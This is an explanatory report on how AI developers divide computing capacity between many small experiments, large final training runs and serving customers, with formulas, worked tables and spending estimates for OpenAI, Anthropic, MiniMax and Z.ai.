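# Parallel Experiments and Single Large Training Runs: What AI Companies Do With Growing Computing Capacity, and Which Use Drives Progress

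## Training runs, experiments and the compute they share

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop their models on large stocks of specialised chips in data centers. A company can join tens of thousands of these chips for months to train one very large model. It can also divide them among thousands of small runs that test ideas for later models, train several large models side by side, or use them to answer customers' requests. Compute means the amount of calculation that a job uses or that a company has available. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time, so companies have to choose how to divide their compute, and analysts disagree about which use does most for progress in AI.

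### What happens in a training run

A language model is a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through a huge collection of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. A number called the loss measures how far off the predictions were. The training program calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the process on new batches of text many thousands of times. Many chips can share the work within one of these steps, but the steps must run in order because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced.

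Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces attempts at a task, a grader (often another program) scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Developers use the term "post-training" for reinforcement learning and other late stages, such as training on example answers.

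The "training run" behind a released model is a chain of runs that includes some experiments. Few developers publish a timetable of these runs, but the Allen Institute for AI did in *Olmo 3* (2025), its technical report on a family of open models. The developers had a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about nine. During those nine days, they ran each post-training stage several times with different learning rates (the size of the parameter changes) and other settings. After the release, they continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as a new version.

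### Operations, chip-hours and dollars

The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. For ordinary language models, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives a rule of thumb:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the adjustments. Training a model with 100 billion parameters once on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts.

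Companies rent or buy chips, though, and not operations. Getting from FLOP to chip-hours requires the chip's peak speed and its utilization, meaning the fraction of that peak which the chip reaches in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent. Multiplying the chip-hours by a rental price then gives a cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

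cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For the Nvidia H800, a chip common in China, the estimate assumes a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 15 to 35 percent utilization in pretraining, and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The example run would then need 4.8 million chip-hours at the highest utilization and 11.2 million at the lowest. Even an outsider who knew the run's FLOP exactly could only place its cost between $7 million and $34 million, a nearly fivefold range.

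Utilization also varies with the kind of work. In reinforcement learning the model has to write out its attempts token by token, which keeps chips waiting. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 5 to 20 percent for this work in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. By the accounting in *EngGPT2* (2026), a paper by the developers of a small model of that name, post-training took about 4,000 of 250,000 chip-hours, or 1.6 percent, but at a utilization well below 10 percent it supplied only about 0.6 percent of the model's 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. Experiments also lower utilization, because chips sit idle between runs, jobs fail, and researchers stop to look for bugs. Where that happens, experiments take a larger share of a company's money than of its FLOP.

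### Sorting a company's jobs

A company's capacity is the compute it can use in a given period across all sites, so one big data center may be only part of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes this capacity from the compute a company owns, because some leading developers rent most of their chips from cloud companies.

Take an invented company that rents 10,000 chips for 100 days and so has a capacity of 24 million chip-hours.

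| Job | Million chip-hours | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 8.0 | Serving, outside R&D |
| Spare chips and downtime | 1.5 | Idle, outside R&D |
| Pretraining the model it releases | 4.0 | Final training run |
| Reinforcement learning for that model | 1.0 | Final training run |
| 1,500 small runs testing data and settings | 3.0 | Experiments |
| A reduced version of the planned large run | 0.5 | Experiment (a trial run) |
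| Generating synthetic training text | 1.5 | Borderline |
| A large run stopped halfway | 2.0 | Borderline |
| A finished model that stays in-house | 2.5 | Borderline |

The final training run is the run, or chain of runs, that produces the released version of a model, including any later reinforcement learning. An experiment is any run that researchers do to learn something rather than to produce a released model. A trial run, which engineers often call a "derisking run", is an experiment in which a company tries a partial or smaller version of a planned large run to find faults before starting the full one. R&D compute is all the compute the company uses to develop models, here 14.5 million chip-hours. Experiment compute is R&D compute minus the compute used for final training runs, here 9.5 million chip-hours.

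Experiment compute is whatever remains after subtracting the other categories, so it includes more than experiments. Only 3.5 million of the 9.5 million chip-hours went to runs done to learn something. The other 6 million went to the three borderline jobs, each of which could reasonably be counted in another category.

The in-house model may have gone through the same training as a released one. If the company puts it on sale next spring, 2.5 million chip-hours move from experiment compute to final training runs, although the work has not changed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute that companies leave out discarded versions and branches, reasoning that their information does not explicitly enter the final model. That seems right for the abandoned run if the company starts afresh. But if it restarts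 from a saved copy of the half-trained model, the chip-hours spent up to that copy helped produce the release and belong with the final run.

Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. Because the new model trains directly on this text, the compute used to generate it could fairly be called training compute, and the European Union's guidelines on its AI Act count it that way, according to the trade publication PPC Land. This report counts it as R&D compute but not as part of the final run.

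Final training runs take about a third of the invented company's R&D compute if all three borderline jobs stay in the remainder, and three quarters if all three are counted as final training runs. Real companies have other uses that are hard to classify, such as running coding agents for their own researchers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that companies disclose how they use their chips, gives such internal use its own category. Dean and Larsen also acknowledge that they have no crisp definition of the work that improves capabilities.

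Published figures usually cover only one class of compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the cost of its V3 model at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800-hours at an assumed $2 each. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) limits that figure to the official training and excludes earlier research and ablations, which are comparisons of runs with and without one component. The figure is therefore the cost of a final training run, not the full cost of developing the model. Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI's final runs cost in 2024 also excludes trial runs. Anthropic's 2026 stock market filing uses broader categories, R&D and serving customers, and Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that R&D took the larger part.

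In *LinMix* (2026), a research project on how to mix sources of training text, almost all the experiments were tiny, but a few dozen larger ones used most of the reported compute. The researchers trained 7,168 tiny models, which together used about 6,600 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip they used). Another 44 runs on models of one to four billion parameters used about 25,000 GPU-hours. The whole project used an estimated 51,000 GPU-hours, including a third that went to preliminary work and failed jobs and isn't included in the reported results.

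### Better methods as extra compute

Experiments pay off mainly through algorithmic progress: improvements in methods and data that let a model reach the same capability with less training compute. The name is a little misleading, since cleaner or better-chosen training text counts too. To put such improvements on the same scale as larger runs, researchers use effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency of the methods × training compute

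Efficiency here is relative to the methods used at a fixed starting point, which have an efficiency of 1. A new method that needs half as much compute to reach a given capability has an efficiency of 2, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with it matches a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods. If the company also triples the size of the run, effective compute rises sixfold.

In an early use of the idea, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Growth in compute itself accounted for a factor of 300,000, and better methods accounted for the remaining factor of 25. They thought the factor of 25 was conservative, and were unsure whether compute or better methods had mattered more.

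Efficiency depends on the measure of performance, as Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, so one method can have different efficiencies for predicting text and for writing code. Efficiency can also change with the size of the run. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of an innovation that saves a factor of two on a tiny model and a factor of ten on an enormous one, which the formula's single efficiency number cannot represent. *GATE* also notes that effective compute does not distinguish calculations that can run in parallel from those that must run in sequence, which matters when comparing a thousand small runs with one long one.

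Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can make an existing capability far cheaper to reproduce. But as Epoch AI observes in a newsletter on software progress, it does not let a company go beyond what its largest training run could already reach.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When people say that experiments drive AI progress more than large training runs do, they may mean any of three things:

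1. The spending claim: most R&D compute goes to experiments.
2. The methods claim: most progress comes from better methods, and less from larger runs.
3. The marginal claim: one more unit of compute is worth more in experiments than in the largest run.

The spending claim is about where the money goes, and the available estimates favor it, at least if "experiments" covers all spending other than final runs. The methods claim is about how much each of the two factors in effective compute contributed to its past growth. Only the marginal claim is about what a company should do with its next chip. None of the three claims implies another.

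A company may give most of its compute to one use even though an additional unit would help more in the other. Suppose that doubling experiment compute doubles the efficiency of a company's methods, and that the company gives 60 units of compute to experiments and 40 to its final run. Its effective compute is then proportional to 60 × 40 = 2,400. One more unit for experiments raises this to 61 × 40 = 2,440, while one more unit for the final run raises it to 60 × 41 = 2,460. Experiments get most of the compute, but the next unit is worth more in the final run. If the two amounts were swapped, the final run would get most of the compute and the next unit would be worth more in experiments. The assumed rate of return is only illustrative, but the same mismatch can arise at other rates.

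A company's accounts also don't show where its progress came from. A company behind the frontier can pick up methods from publications and rumors, or train on text from a leading model, as Denain and Wu describe. It could owe most of its progress to better methods while running few experiments of its own. Another company could spend heavily on experiments that mostly fail, or on trial runs that only keep a large run from breaking down, while its models improve mainly because its training runs get larger.

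The marginal claim does not follow from the methods claim. Even if better methods brought most of the past gains, the next unit of compute need not go to finding more of them, because some methods show their full benefit only in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from such methods and may need ever more compute to appear. A company that already has excellent methods could then gain most by using them in a bigger run. The reverse is also possible. A company that has spent years enlarging its runs and neglecting research may have many untested ideas that take little compute to test. Experiments would then be the better use of its next unit, even though size brought nearly all its past progress.

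The marginal value of compute for experiments also depends on a company's researchers. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is useful only if researchers have experiments worth running. Extra chips for experiments therefore help a company with many untested ideas much more than one with few. This means the best use of new chips can differ between companies and change over time within one company. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but expected training runs to start growing again as more chips arrived.

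## How many experiments a given capacity can run

A chip does a certain number of operations per second and a run takes a certain number of operations, so one division gives the number of runs that fit into a period:

number of runs = chips × peak speed × utilization × time ÷ FLOP per run

A company with one million Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would do 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second if its runs reached 40 percent of that peak. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that comes to about 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how many runs of different sizes this company could do in that time, and how many a company with a tenth of the chips could do.

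| Size of each run (FLOP) | Runs in 90 days, 1,000,000 chips | Runs in 90 days, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10²⁶ | 31 | 3 |
| 10²⁵ | 310 | 31 |
| 10²⁴ | 3,100 | 310 |

The smaller company would need 900 days for the largest run in the table, and its methods would be badly out of date by then. But it could still do 310 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a quarter, which is plenty for research on training methods.

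The number of runs is the same however the company arranges them. Each of the 31 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP could use about 32,000 chips for the full 90 days, or all million chips for just under three days. The arrangement matters a good deal to the researchers, because parallel runs all finish at the end, while sequential runs let them use each result to plan the next.

Real companies own or rent chips of different speeds, which analysts convert into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The H100's 8-bit peak is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about twice its peak for the more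 precise 16-bit numbers, which the example uses. A company that trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization could therefore do about twice as many runs as the table shows.

### Fixed sizes and fixed fractions

More chips always allow more runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, but whether they also allow more runs that are large by the standards of the day depends on how fast the size of the largest run grows.

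Suppose the company sets aside its million chips for experiments for 90 days each year, and quadruples its number of chips every year. Suppose also that its largest training run starts at 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Year | Runs of 10²⁴ FLOP | Runs a tenth the size of the largest, if the largest grows 4× a year | The same, if the largest grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 12,400 | 100 | 80 |
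| 2 | 50,000 | 100 | 64 |

After two years, the company can do sixteen times as many runs of a fixed size. The number of runs it can do with a tenth of the largest run's compute does not increase, and may fall by a third. The fixed-size runs also become less like the largest run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP falls from 0.3 percent of the largest run's compute to about 0.02 percent or less.

These growth rates are close to real ones. OpenAI's capacity rose from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a factor of 17, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth trend for the largest language model training runs at four to five times a year, or 16 to 25 times over two years. If OpenAI's own runs followed that trend and experiments kept the same share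 of its capacity, the number of experiments it could run at any fixed fraction of its largest run's compute stayed about level or fell by up to a third. The evidence is thin because few developers have disclosed the size of their runs since early 2025. The trend can also break for a time, as it seems to have done with GPT-5, and when the largest run stops growing, new chips allow more experiments of every size.

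OpenAI kept up partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, which is slower than the trend for the largest training runs. The number of runs of the largest current size that the world's compute could support therefore fell by 25 to 40 percent that year. A company can offset this by increasing its share of the compute, but not indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the total triples. Within five years they hold about four fifths of it. After that, either their largest runs grow more slowly or they have fewer experiments near the size of those runs.

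### Counting near-frontier experiments

A near-frontier experiment is one whose size is a substantial fraction of the largest current training run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, an economic study of whether a shortage of compute could hold back AI research, use this formula for their number:

near-frontier experiments = x × (experiment compute ÷ training compute)

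The ratio alone is the number of full-size experiments the company could run. The factor x, which is at least 1, is the gain from extrapolating from smaller runs. If researchers could learn as much from a run one thousandth the size as from a full-size run, x is 1,000. A company that gives equal compute to experiments and training could then run 1,000 useful experiments instead of one at full size.

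When x is large, the name "near-frontier" is slightly misleading, because the experiments are small and only their lessons apply to the frontier. Whitfill and Wu also use a single value of x for all research, but it must vary by question. Researchers can predict a good learning rate from much smaller runs than they would need to evaluate a method whose benefit shows up only in large ones.

Extrapolation also usually takes more than one run, since researchers need several sizes to see a trend. Runs at a thousandth, a three-hundredth and a hundredth of full size together use 1.4 percent of the full run's compute. A company that needs all three to answer one question has an x of about 70, even though its smallest run is a thousandth of full size.

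Whitfill and Wu point out that better training methods do not raise the ratio, because they increase the effective compute of experiments and of the large run by the same proportion. So if a company's experiment compute and its largest run both grow fourfold, it can get more near-frontier experiments only by becoming better at extrapolating.

### Why a large run needs chips in one place

The formula for the number of runs treats a million chips as a single pool. This is nearly right for small runs, but a large run needs chips with fast links between them, because the chips exchange results throughout training.

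Engineers can split one run over many chips in several ways. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of each batch of text. The groups then have to combine their results before any of them can start the next step. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that each group receives about two numbers per parameter at every step, or 200 billion numbers for a model with 100 billion parameters. A run can have hundreds of thousands of steps. Engineers can also split the calculation inside each layer of the model, or give different layers to different chips. Large runs combine all of these methods, and each method adds to the data that chips have to exchange.

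Small models are much easier to train across many machines. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining*, a 2025 report on training models of 120 to 350 million parameters, found that training speed rose roughly in proportion to the number of machines, up to 128, and states that the network was not the bottleneck.

As these researchers' models grew, memory limits cut the batch size from 184 samples for the smallest model to 20 for the largest.

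Anthropic's planned data centers illustrate how splitting capacity across sites limits large runs but not small ones. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists five that outside companies are building for it, with between 168 and 430 megawatts of computing equipment each and 1,428 megawatts in all. Google's existing AI chips provide about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, by Epoch AI's figures, and newer chips should provide more. At that rate, and with the speed and utilization of the earlier example, the largest site could complete a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. The five sites together could supply 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but a single run could use all of it only if it spanned every site. The smallest site could complete about 520 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same 90 days.

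Capacity is split across different kinds of chips as well as different sites. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and its stock market filing describes software that assigns jobs to chips and cloud providers. Building that software took "years of significant investment," according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Such software can run thousands of small jobs wherever chips are free, but it cannot turn scattered chips of different kinds into one fast cluster.

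### How far more chips shorten a run

Training steps have to follow one another, so the main way to use more chips on a run is to put more text into each step and take fewer steps. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the parameters. Beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, the estimate is already good enough that more text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give a formula that earlier researchers proposed for this:

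progress per step = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, each training step makes half the maximum possible progress. If the company doubles both the chips and the batch size, each step makes two thirds of the maximum, so the run needs only a quarter fewer steps and uses 50 percent more compute in total. Increasing both tenfold would shorten the run by only 45 percent.

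Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the limit directly. They took copies of two open models, with one and seven billion parameters, saved at different points in training. They trained each copy on another two billion tokens with various batch sizes to find the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. That size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens for both models. When they retrained the smaller model with a batch that grew during training, they needed 43 percent fewer steps and got a slightly lower loss.

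The exact formula is doubtful. Merrill and colleagues found that the usual way of estimating the critical batch size from the variation between training examples gave figures too low by several orders of magnitude. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the theory behind it no longer fits current pretraining. Training steps must still run in order, though. With 17 million tokens in each batch, a run on 10 trillion tokens takes about 600,000 steps. If communication between chips means each step takes at least one second, the run lasts at least about a week, however many chips the company has.

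A fixed training time also limits how large a run can get. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled three-month training runs on H100 chips and found that utilization starts to fall above about 10²⁸ FLOP, because chips spend more of their time moving data. Faster specialised links could raise that point to about 10³⁰ FLOP. At about 10³¹ FLOP, the delay in each message between chips makes it impossible to finish the run in three months at any utilization. One reason is that the critical batch size may grow only with the sixth root of training compute. A run with ten times the compute needs ten times as many chips to finish in the same time, but by that estimate its batch can be only about 1.5 times as large.

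This is a theoretical model, and the limits it predicts would change if developers found ways to train with much larger batches or made models wider and shallower. The single run of 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the example is only a factor of three below the point where utilization starts to fall. If the company quadrupled its chips, the simple formula would begin to overstate what it could do with them in one run, but not in thousands of small runs.

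### Why ten times the chips do not bring results ten times sooner

Research projects also have steps that must be done in sequence. Suppose a project to develop a new training method has five stages, each needing 10,000 chip-days of compute. The researchers need the results of each stage to plan the next, and they spend two days after each stage on analysis and preparation. The limits on single runs also limit how many chips each stage can use at once.

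| Stage | Most chips it can use | Days with 1,000 chips | Days with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 small runs to find good settings | 10,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 ablations | 5,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 medium-sized runs | 2,500 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 larger runs | 2,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 trial run | 2,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Analysis and preparation | | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 60 | 27 |

Ten times the chips cuts the running time from 50 days to 17, rather than to the 5 that the simple formula predicts, because the small runs at the start become ten times faster but the trial run only twice as fast. The whole project finishes a little over twice as fast, and chips beyond 10,000 would not help.

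If the ablations have two likely outcomes, the company could save another four days by starting the medium-sized runs for both outcomes at the same time as the ablations. This would take exactly 10,000 chips and would use 10,000 chip-days on runs that turn out to be useless.

The extra chips may be better used on other projects. Ten teams, each with 1,000 chips, could finish ten such projects in 60 days, so the company would get ten times as many results, though none sooner. That assumes it has ten good projects that do not overlap and the people to run them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, includes a parameter λ for such overlap. In the model, multiplying research effort by ten multiplies the rate of progress by 10 to the power λ. If λ were 0.5, a value chosen here only for illustration, progress would be about 3.2 times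 as fast.

### Idle chips, failures and queues

The 40 percent utilization in the example applies while a run is going well. If chips are running jobs only 80 percent of the time, and failures waste 5 percent of the work, overall utilization drops to about 30 percent. The company can then complete 24 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days instead of 31.

Keeping every chip busy has a drawback too, because researchers then wait longer for chips. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one machine and jobs that arrive at random, the average wait is four times the length of an average job when the machine is busy 80 percent of the time, and nineteen times when it is busy 95 percent of the time. A cluster that can run many jobs at once has much shorter waits, but they still grow as it gets busier. A big job makes the problem worse, since the company may have to leave chips idle until enough are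 free to start it.

Some idle time occurs within large runs. When different groups of chips hold different layers, the groups with later layers wait for work from the earlier ones. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the idle share for a basic schedule as (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m), where p is the number of groups and m is the number of portions engineers split the batch into. With eight groups, chips are idle 47 percent of the time if the batch is split into eight portions and 10 percent if it is split into 64. Newer schedules can remove the wait almost entirely but need more memory.

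### What the leading developers can run

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the total computing capacity that each of five American developers used at the end of 2025, including capacity for serving customers. The last column applies the speed and utilization from the earlier example to all of that capacity. The largest known training run in late 2024 used about 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median estimate | 90 percent range | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days (range) |
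|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 54 (39–68) |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 49 (31–79) |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 37 (26–53) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 31 (19–51) |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 19 (17–22) |

The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of its data centers, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using the mix of models that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave almost the same result, 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo, and so on what OpenAI believed about a competitor. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but its reported cloud spending for the year was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Rapid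 growth late in 2025 or cheaper chips might explain the gap. The estimates for Google and Meta are uncertain mainly because Epoch AI had to guess how much of each parent company's compute goes to its AI lab, and it calls its own range for Meta "vibe-sy".

Only part of this capacity is available for development. OpenAI used about half of its capacity for R&D in 2025, roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough for 28 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Epoch AI notes that a million H100-equivalents could carry dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once. A rough comparison with Llama 3 405B supports this. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100s, with around twice the training compute of GPT-4, and a million chips would be enough for 62 such runs at once. But GPT-4 dates from 2023. If a developer's newest model needs 300,000 chips, 900,000 chips allow only three such runs at once, with nothing left for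 smaller experiments.

Capacity has grown a great deal since the end of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have five to six gigawatts by the end of the year, which would give OpenAI roughly four times as many H100-equivalents as a year earlier. Anthropic has also agreed to rent a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI, so some of the capacity in the table has moved from one company to another. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

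If OpenAI's capacity did quadruple, it now has about seven million H100-equivalents. Under the example's assumptions, these could do about 22,000 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, or 220 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A single run on all of them over the same period would use 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, beyond the point where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to start falling.

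## What AI companies spend on experiments and on final runs

Few companies disclose how they divide their development compute between experiments and the runs that produce released models. The best evidence is a set of estimates by Denain and Wu, who compared what three companies spent on R&D compute with what their released models probably cost to train.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
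|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The last column is the product of the two before it. The other 77 to 90 percent of spending is counted as experiment compute, though this category also includes other uses.

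### How the estimates work

The two Chinese companies' R&D spending comes from their accounts. To calculate the cost of their final runs, Denain and Wu estimated each model's training FLOP and converted it to dollars with the formula from the first section. When a company released both a base model and a version with further training, they counted the base model only once.

A company pays for a training run months before the model comes out. Denain and Wu assumed a delay of one quarter, so they compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. They shifted the dates for Z.ai in the same way.

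To get error ranges, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times, each time choosing the utilization, the price and any unknown FLOP figures at random from plausible ranges. In each round they applied the same price and utilization to all models. This correctly widens the error ranges, because if chips really cost $3 an hour and not $2, every model cost more than estimated and the errors don't average out.

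The figures for OpenAI have weaker sources. Epoch AI relied on press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on "training" compute and $1 billion on "research" compute in 2024. The $1 billion was one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which gives $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. If it was three years, the total would be $6 billion, and final runs would account for 8 percent of it. The press reports are also based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections.

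GPT-4.5 accounted for roughly $390 million, or about four fifths, of OpenAI's estimated spending on final runs. Epoch AI knew more about the training cluster than about the number of FLOP used, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the geometric means of three ranges: 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

### How far off the shares could be

OpenAI's final runs almost certainly took less than half of its R&D compute. At the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion. The other models would add just under $0.5 billion if each used the most FLOP that Epoch AI's ranges allow, at 40 percent utilization and $3 per chip-hour. The total would be about a third of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute.

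GPT-4.5 came out in the last quarter that Epoch AI counted. If OpenAI had released it a quarter later, the same method would have given a much lower share, about 2 percent, even though OpenAI would have used its chips in 2024 in the same way. One year's share depends heavily on the release date when a company trains a very large model only every year or two.

The uncertainty about MiniMax comes mostly from a video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu's 90 percent range for its training cost is $5 million to $51 million, or 4 to 36 percent of MiniMax's R&D compute. Without the Hailuo models, the share MiniMax spent on final runs falls to 12.2 percent, with a range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That figure is somewhat too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's training from the final runs but leaves the research on Hailuo in the total.

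MiniMax's total may also be too low. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI gives $142 million of R&D compute for the first nine months of 2025 alone, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for a full year that includes those months. If the nine-month figure is right, the full-year total was probably higher and the share spent on final runs lower. Z.ai's share is probably too high as well, because its reported spending covers only fees to outside compute suppliers and leaves out its own hardware.

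All these are shares of dollars. Shares of FLOP would be different because experiments leave chips idle more often than large runs do. If final runs take 10 percent of a company's spending and reach 40 percent utilization, while everything else reaches 20 percent, final runs account for 18 percent of the FLOP. Reinforcement learning narrows the gap because its utilization is low even in final runs.

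### The reported ratio of 1:3

A research-to-training ratio of 1:3 has also been reported for OpenAI in 2024, which seems to make training much the larger use. The ratio probably comes from the same accounts, which list $1 billion for research and $3 billion for training.

If so, different definitions explain most of the conflict. Final runs cost only about $0.5 billion, so about $2.5 billion of the "training" money must have gone to other work, such as trial runs, large experiments and models that OpenAI did not release in the period. The $1 billion for research is also only one year's share of a larger bill. If that bill covers two years, as Epoch AI guesses, the ratio of research to training becomes 2:3, even if no runs are reclassified. Epoch AI added the two together because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between them.

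Whitfill and Wu's count of near-frontier experiments is proportional to the ratio of spending on experiments to spending on final runs. That ratio is a third by the 1:3 figure and about 9.4 by Epoch AI's estimates, so the count is about 28 times as high with Epoch AI's estimates.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Newer figures are better at separating R&D from serving customers than at separating final runs from experiments.

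| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving compute | R&D share of the two | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Press reports and a guess about accounting |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Press reports |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Stock market filing |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Stock market filing |
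| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third of $8.9 billion | More than half | Stock market filing |

Epoch AI calls its 2025 figures for Anthropic "somewhat speculative". The $4.1 billion is what Anthropic reportedly spent on training its models, which Epoch AI takes to mean all R&D compute. For the $2.7 billion, Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic's whole cost of sales was compute. The 2026 figures are from Anthropic's filing, as Downing reports them, though the serving share is an estimate.

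OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That implies about $17 billion in 2025. OpenAI used around half of its capacity for R&D that year, so its R&D compute cost about $8 billion, up from $5 billion in 2024. Its audited accounts for 2025, which became public through the writer Ed Zitron, roughly fit the $17 billion estimate. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, they show costs of $34 billion, and OpenAI paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. But OpenAI has other suppliers, and some of the money it paid Microsoft may have been for things other than compute.

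In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, more than in the whole first half of the year. If two thirds of that went to R&D, the company spent about $6.7 billion on R&D in three months, compared with $4.1 billion in all of 2025.

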